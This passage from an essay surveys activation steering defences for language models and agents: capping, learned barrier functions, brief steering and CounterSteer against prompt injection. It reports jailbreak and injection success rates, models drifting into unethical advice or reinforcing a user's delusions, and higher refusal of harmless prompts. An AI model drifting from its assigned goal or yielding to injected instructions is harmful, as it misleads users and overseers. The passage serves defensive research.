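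The study also found that the meaning of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in its change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, not on the previous position, which would mean that carry-over is small. But users tend to stay on one topic, so the latest message would also predict the previous position, and the regression can't separate the message's effect from carry-over.

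An abrupt change of subject is a better test, and one of their case studies includes one. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model moved away from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. Later, practical questions such as how a hobby trader should do research brought the internal measure back into the normal range, even though the original instruction was still in the conversation. But Qwen's behaviour recovered only partly, and it refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of its attempts.

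### Activation capping

To keep a model near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues limit how far its activations may move along the axis:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 2 and the position is 3, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the position is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5 units along the axis and raises the position to 2.

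Capping limits the system's state, whereas saturation limits the actuator, and capping has no error sum that could wind up. When the state falls below the threshold, capping corrects the whole shortfall at once. Above the threshold, it does nothing. It may act quite often in practice, because the chosen threshold was close to the average position of the models' normal replies.

Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. This is a good result for such a simple edit, but it may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the settings using the same tests. Many harmful replies remained. If 80% of the prompts elicited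 harmful replies without capping, about 32% would still do so with it.

They also replayed several conversations that had gone badly, with the same user messages but with capping on. Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it hedged and did not reinforce the delusions. Capping was on from the first token of each replay, though, so the model never had to return from a drifted state.

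### A learned safe region

A single axis can't describe a safe region with a complicated shape. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train small neural networks to separate the activations of safe and unsafe replies. Each network computes a number b(h) that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. Control engineers call such a function a control barrier function if some correction can always satisfy

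rate of change of b ≥ −α·b

If α = 0.1, b may fall by at most 0.2 per step when b = 2. It may not fall at the boundary, where b = 0, and it must rise by at least 0.1 when b = −1. The method, BarrierSteer, checks b at every token. If b is negative, it makes the smallest change to the activation's movement that satisfies the rule.

Unlike capping, this rule lets an activation return to the region gradually. Tran and colleagues used α = 0.01 in their main tests, and at that rate an activation outside the region could take 69 tokens to get halfway back. The rule therefore mainly stops the model from going further into the unsafe region. Real activations won't follow the rule exactly, because it assumes that they change smoothly from one token to the next.

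Tran and colleagues trained a separate neural network barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them. Qwen2 1.5B gave harmful responses 22.77% of the time without barriers, 4.74% on average with one barrier, and 0.86% with all 14. With linear barriers, which have flat boundaries, the rate with all 14 was 2.89%, so most of the reduction did not require curved boundaries.

They also tested attacks on four models. The barriers' training data included nine kinds of attack, though on different harmful requests from those in the test. It did not include the adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model:

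| Model | Nine known attacks, without and with barriers | Adaptive attack, without and with barriers | School mathematics, without and with barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5%, 0.0% | 70%, 53% | 74.2%, 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 20% | 64.2%, 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 2% | 20.9%, 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 25% | 24.9%, 13.0% |

The first two pairs of figures show the attacks' success rates, and the last pair shows accuracy. The known attacks almost stopped working, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time, and Qwen2 lost about half its mathematical accuracy. Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen2 to 3%, but increased the model's refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77%.

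The mathematical guarantee covers only the learned region. If the networks misclassify an unsafe activation as safe, BarrierSteer will leave it there.

### Does the correction have to act at every step?

If the adversarial text stays in the context, it keeps pushing the agent off course, so a correction should lose its effect once it stops, unless it has made a lasting change.

The text a model has already written remains after steering stops. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. In one example, a model asked for drug synthesis instructions began its reply with "Sorry" and continued to refuse without further steering. Brief steering also affected how models formatted their answers after long reasoning.

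The correction seems to have persisted the way an attacked agent's errors do, by shaping what came next. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether this happens through the written words or the model's altered internal state. Their tests cover one reply at a time, so they don't show whether a refusal would hold after the user's next message.

Steering throughout a conversation can itself degrade the model's replies. In a 20-turn test with Qwen3-8B, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the share of replies that both expressed a chosen concept and read fluently. With a common method that adds a steering vector, this share fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck in repetition. With a system prompt instead of steering, it fell from 91% to 71%.

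A third option is to weaken the disturbance at its source. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) finds a direction in the model's activations associated with treating retrieved text as an instruction, and subtracts it from the activations of every tool-result token as the model reads them. The server stores the edited activations, so later tokens use these instead of the originals. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents facing prompt injections, the share of compromised runs fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five models, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

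CounterSteer provides the most relevant evidence for agents with tools, but it makes the same edit whether or not the text contains an attack, so it isn't feedback. It also resisted only 13 of 18 attacks that keep the right tool but change one of its inputs, such as the recipient of a payment. To help an agent that has already read an injection, a harness would presumably have to make the model reread the whole context with the edit switched on.

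### A direction for the assigned goal

Activation feedback needs a sensor that detects the deviation, and the Assistant Axis might miss many deviations in attacked agents. The roles nearest its assistant end include analyst, reviewer and consultant. An agent that has drifted into buying green shares may still write like a careful analyst, so its position on the axis could look normal while it pursued the wrong goal. The axis could also indicate a deviation when the agent is on course, because requests to write in a particular author's voice moved models away from the assistant end even when that was the task.

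A developer could look for a separate direction for each goal, for example by comparing runs that pursue profit with runs that pursue lower emissions. Each direction would have to track the agent's goal rather than its vocabulary, since an agent that sells green shares also writes about them. A direction that separates two sets of texts may still have no effect on behaviour. In Russinovich's tests, some directions distinguished attacks from ordinary text very well, but steering along them didn't change behaviour.

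All of these methods also need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet can't use them, although the model's owner could. Lu and colleagues didn't test frontier models or models trained to reason, so it isn't known how well capping would work on the strongest agents.

### Switching the correction off

No published study seems to have attacked a language model, corrected its activations, and then switched the correction off to see whether the deviation returned. Zhu and Zhu switched their steering off, but they had applied it before the model wrote anything, so there was no earlier deviation that could return.

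Two other studies used steering as the disturbance. *Closing the Loop* (2026) steered a music-composing model towards higher or lower notes, then either stopped steering or used a PID controller to steer it back. Without the controller, the pitch recovered by 36% or 40%, depending on the direction of the push. With it, the pitch recovered by 46% or 66%. The controller therefore helped, and much of the deviation remained after the steering stopped, but a music model may behave differently from a language model agent.

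*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered language models off topic and found that they sometimes corrected themselves while the steering was still on. A group of internal features linked to self-correction was 4.4 times as active as normal while the model was off topic, and still 2.1 times as active after it returned to the topic. An evaluator who read only the text would have missed this activity.

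The missing experiment would be simple to run on an open-weight model. An evaluator could attack an agent, cap its activations for ten turns and then remove the cap, keeping the attacker's text in half of the runs and deleting it in the others. Suppose that the carry-over is 0.6, the retained text adds 0.2 to the deviation each turn, and capping has held the deviation at 0.1. With the text kept, the one-variable model predicts deviations of 0.26, 0.36 and 0.41 over the next three turns, eventually returning to 0.5. With the text deleted, it predicts 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. If the deviation settled well below 0.5 with the text still there, the ten turns of good behaviour in the agent's record would probably be keeping it low, and a temporary correction could have a lasting benefit.
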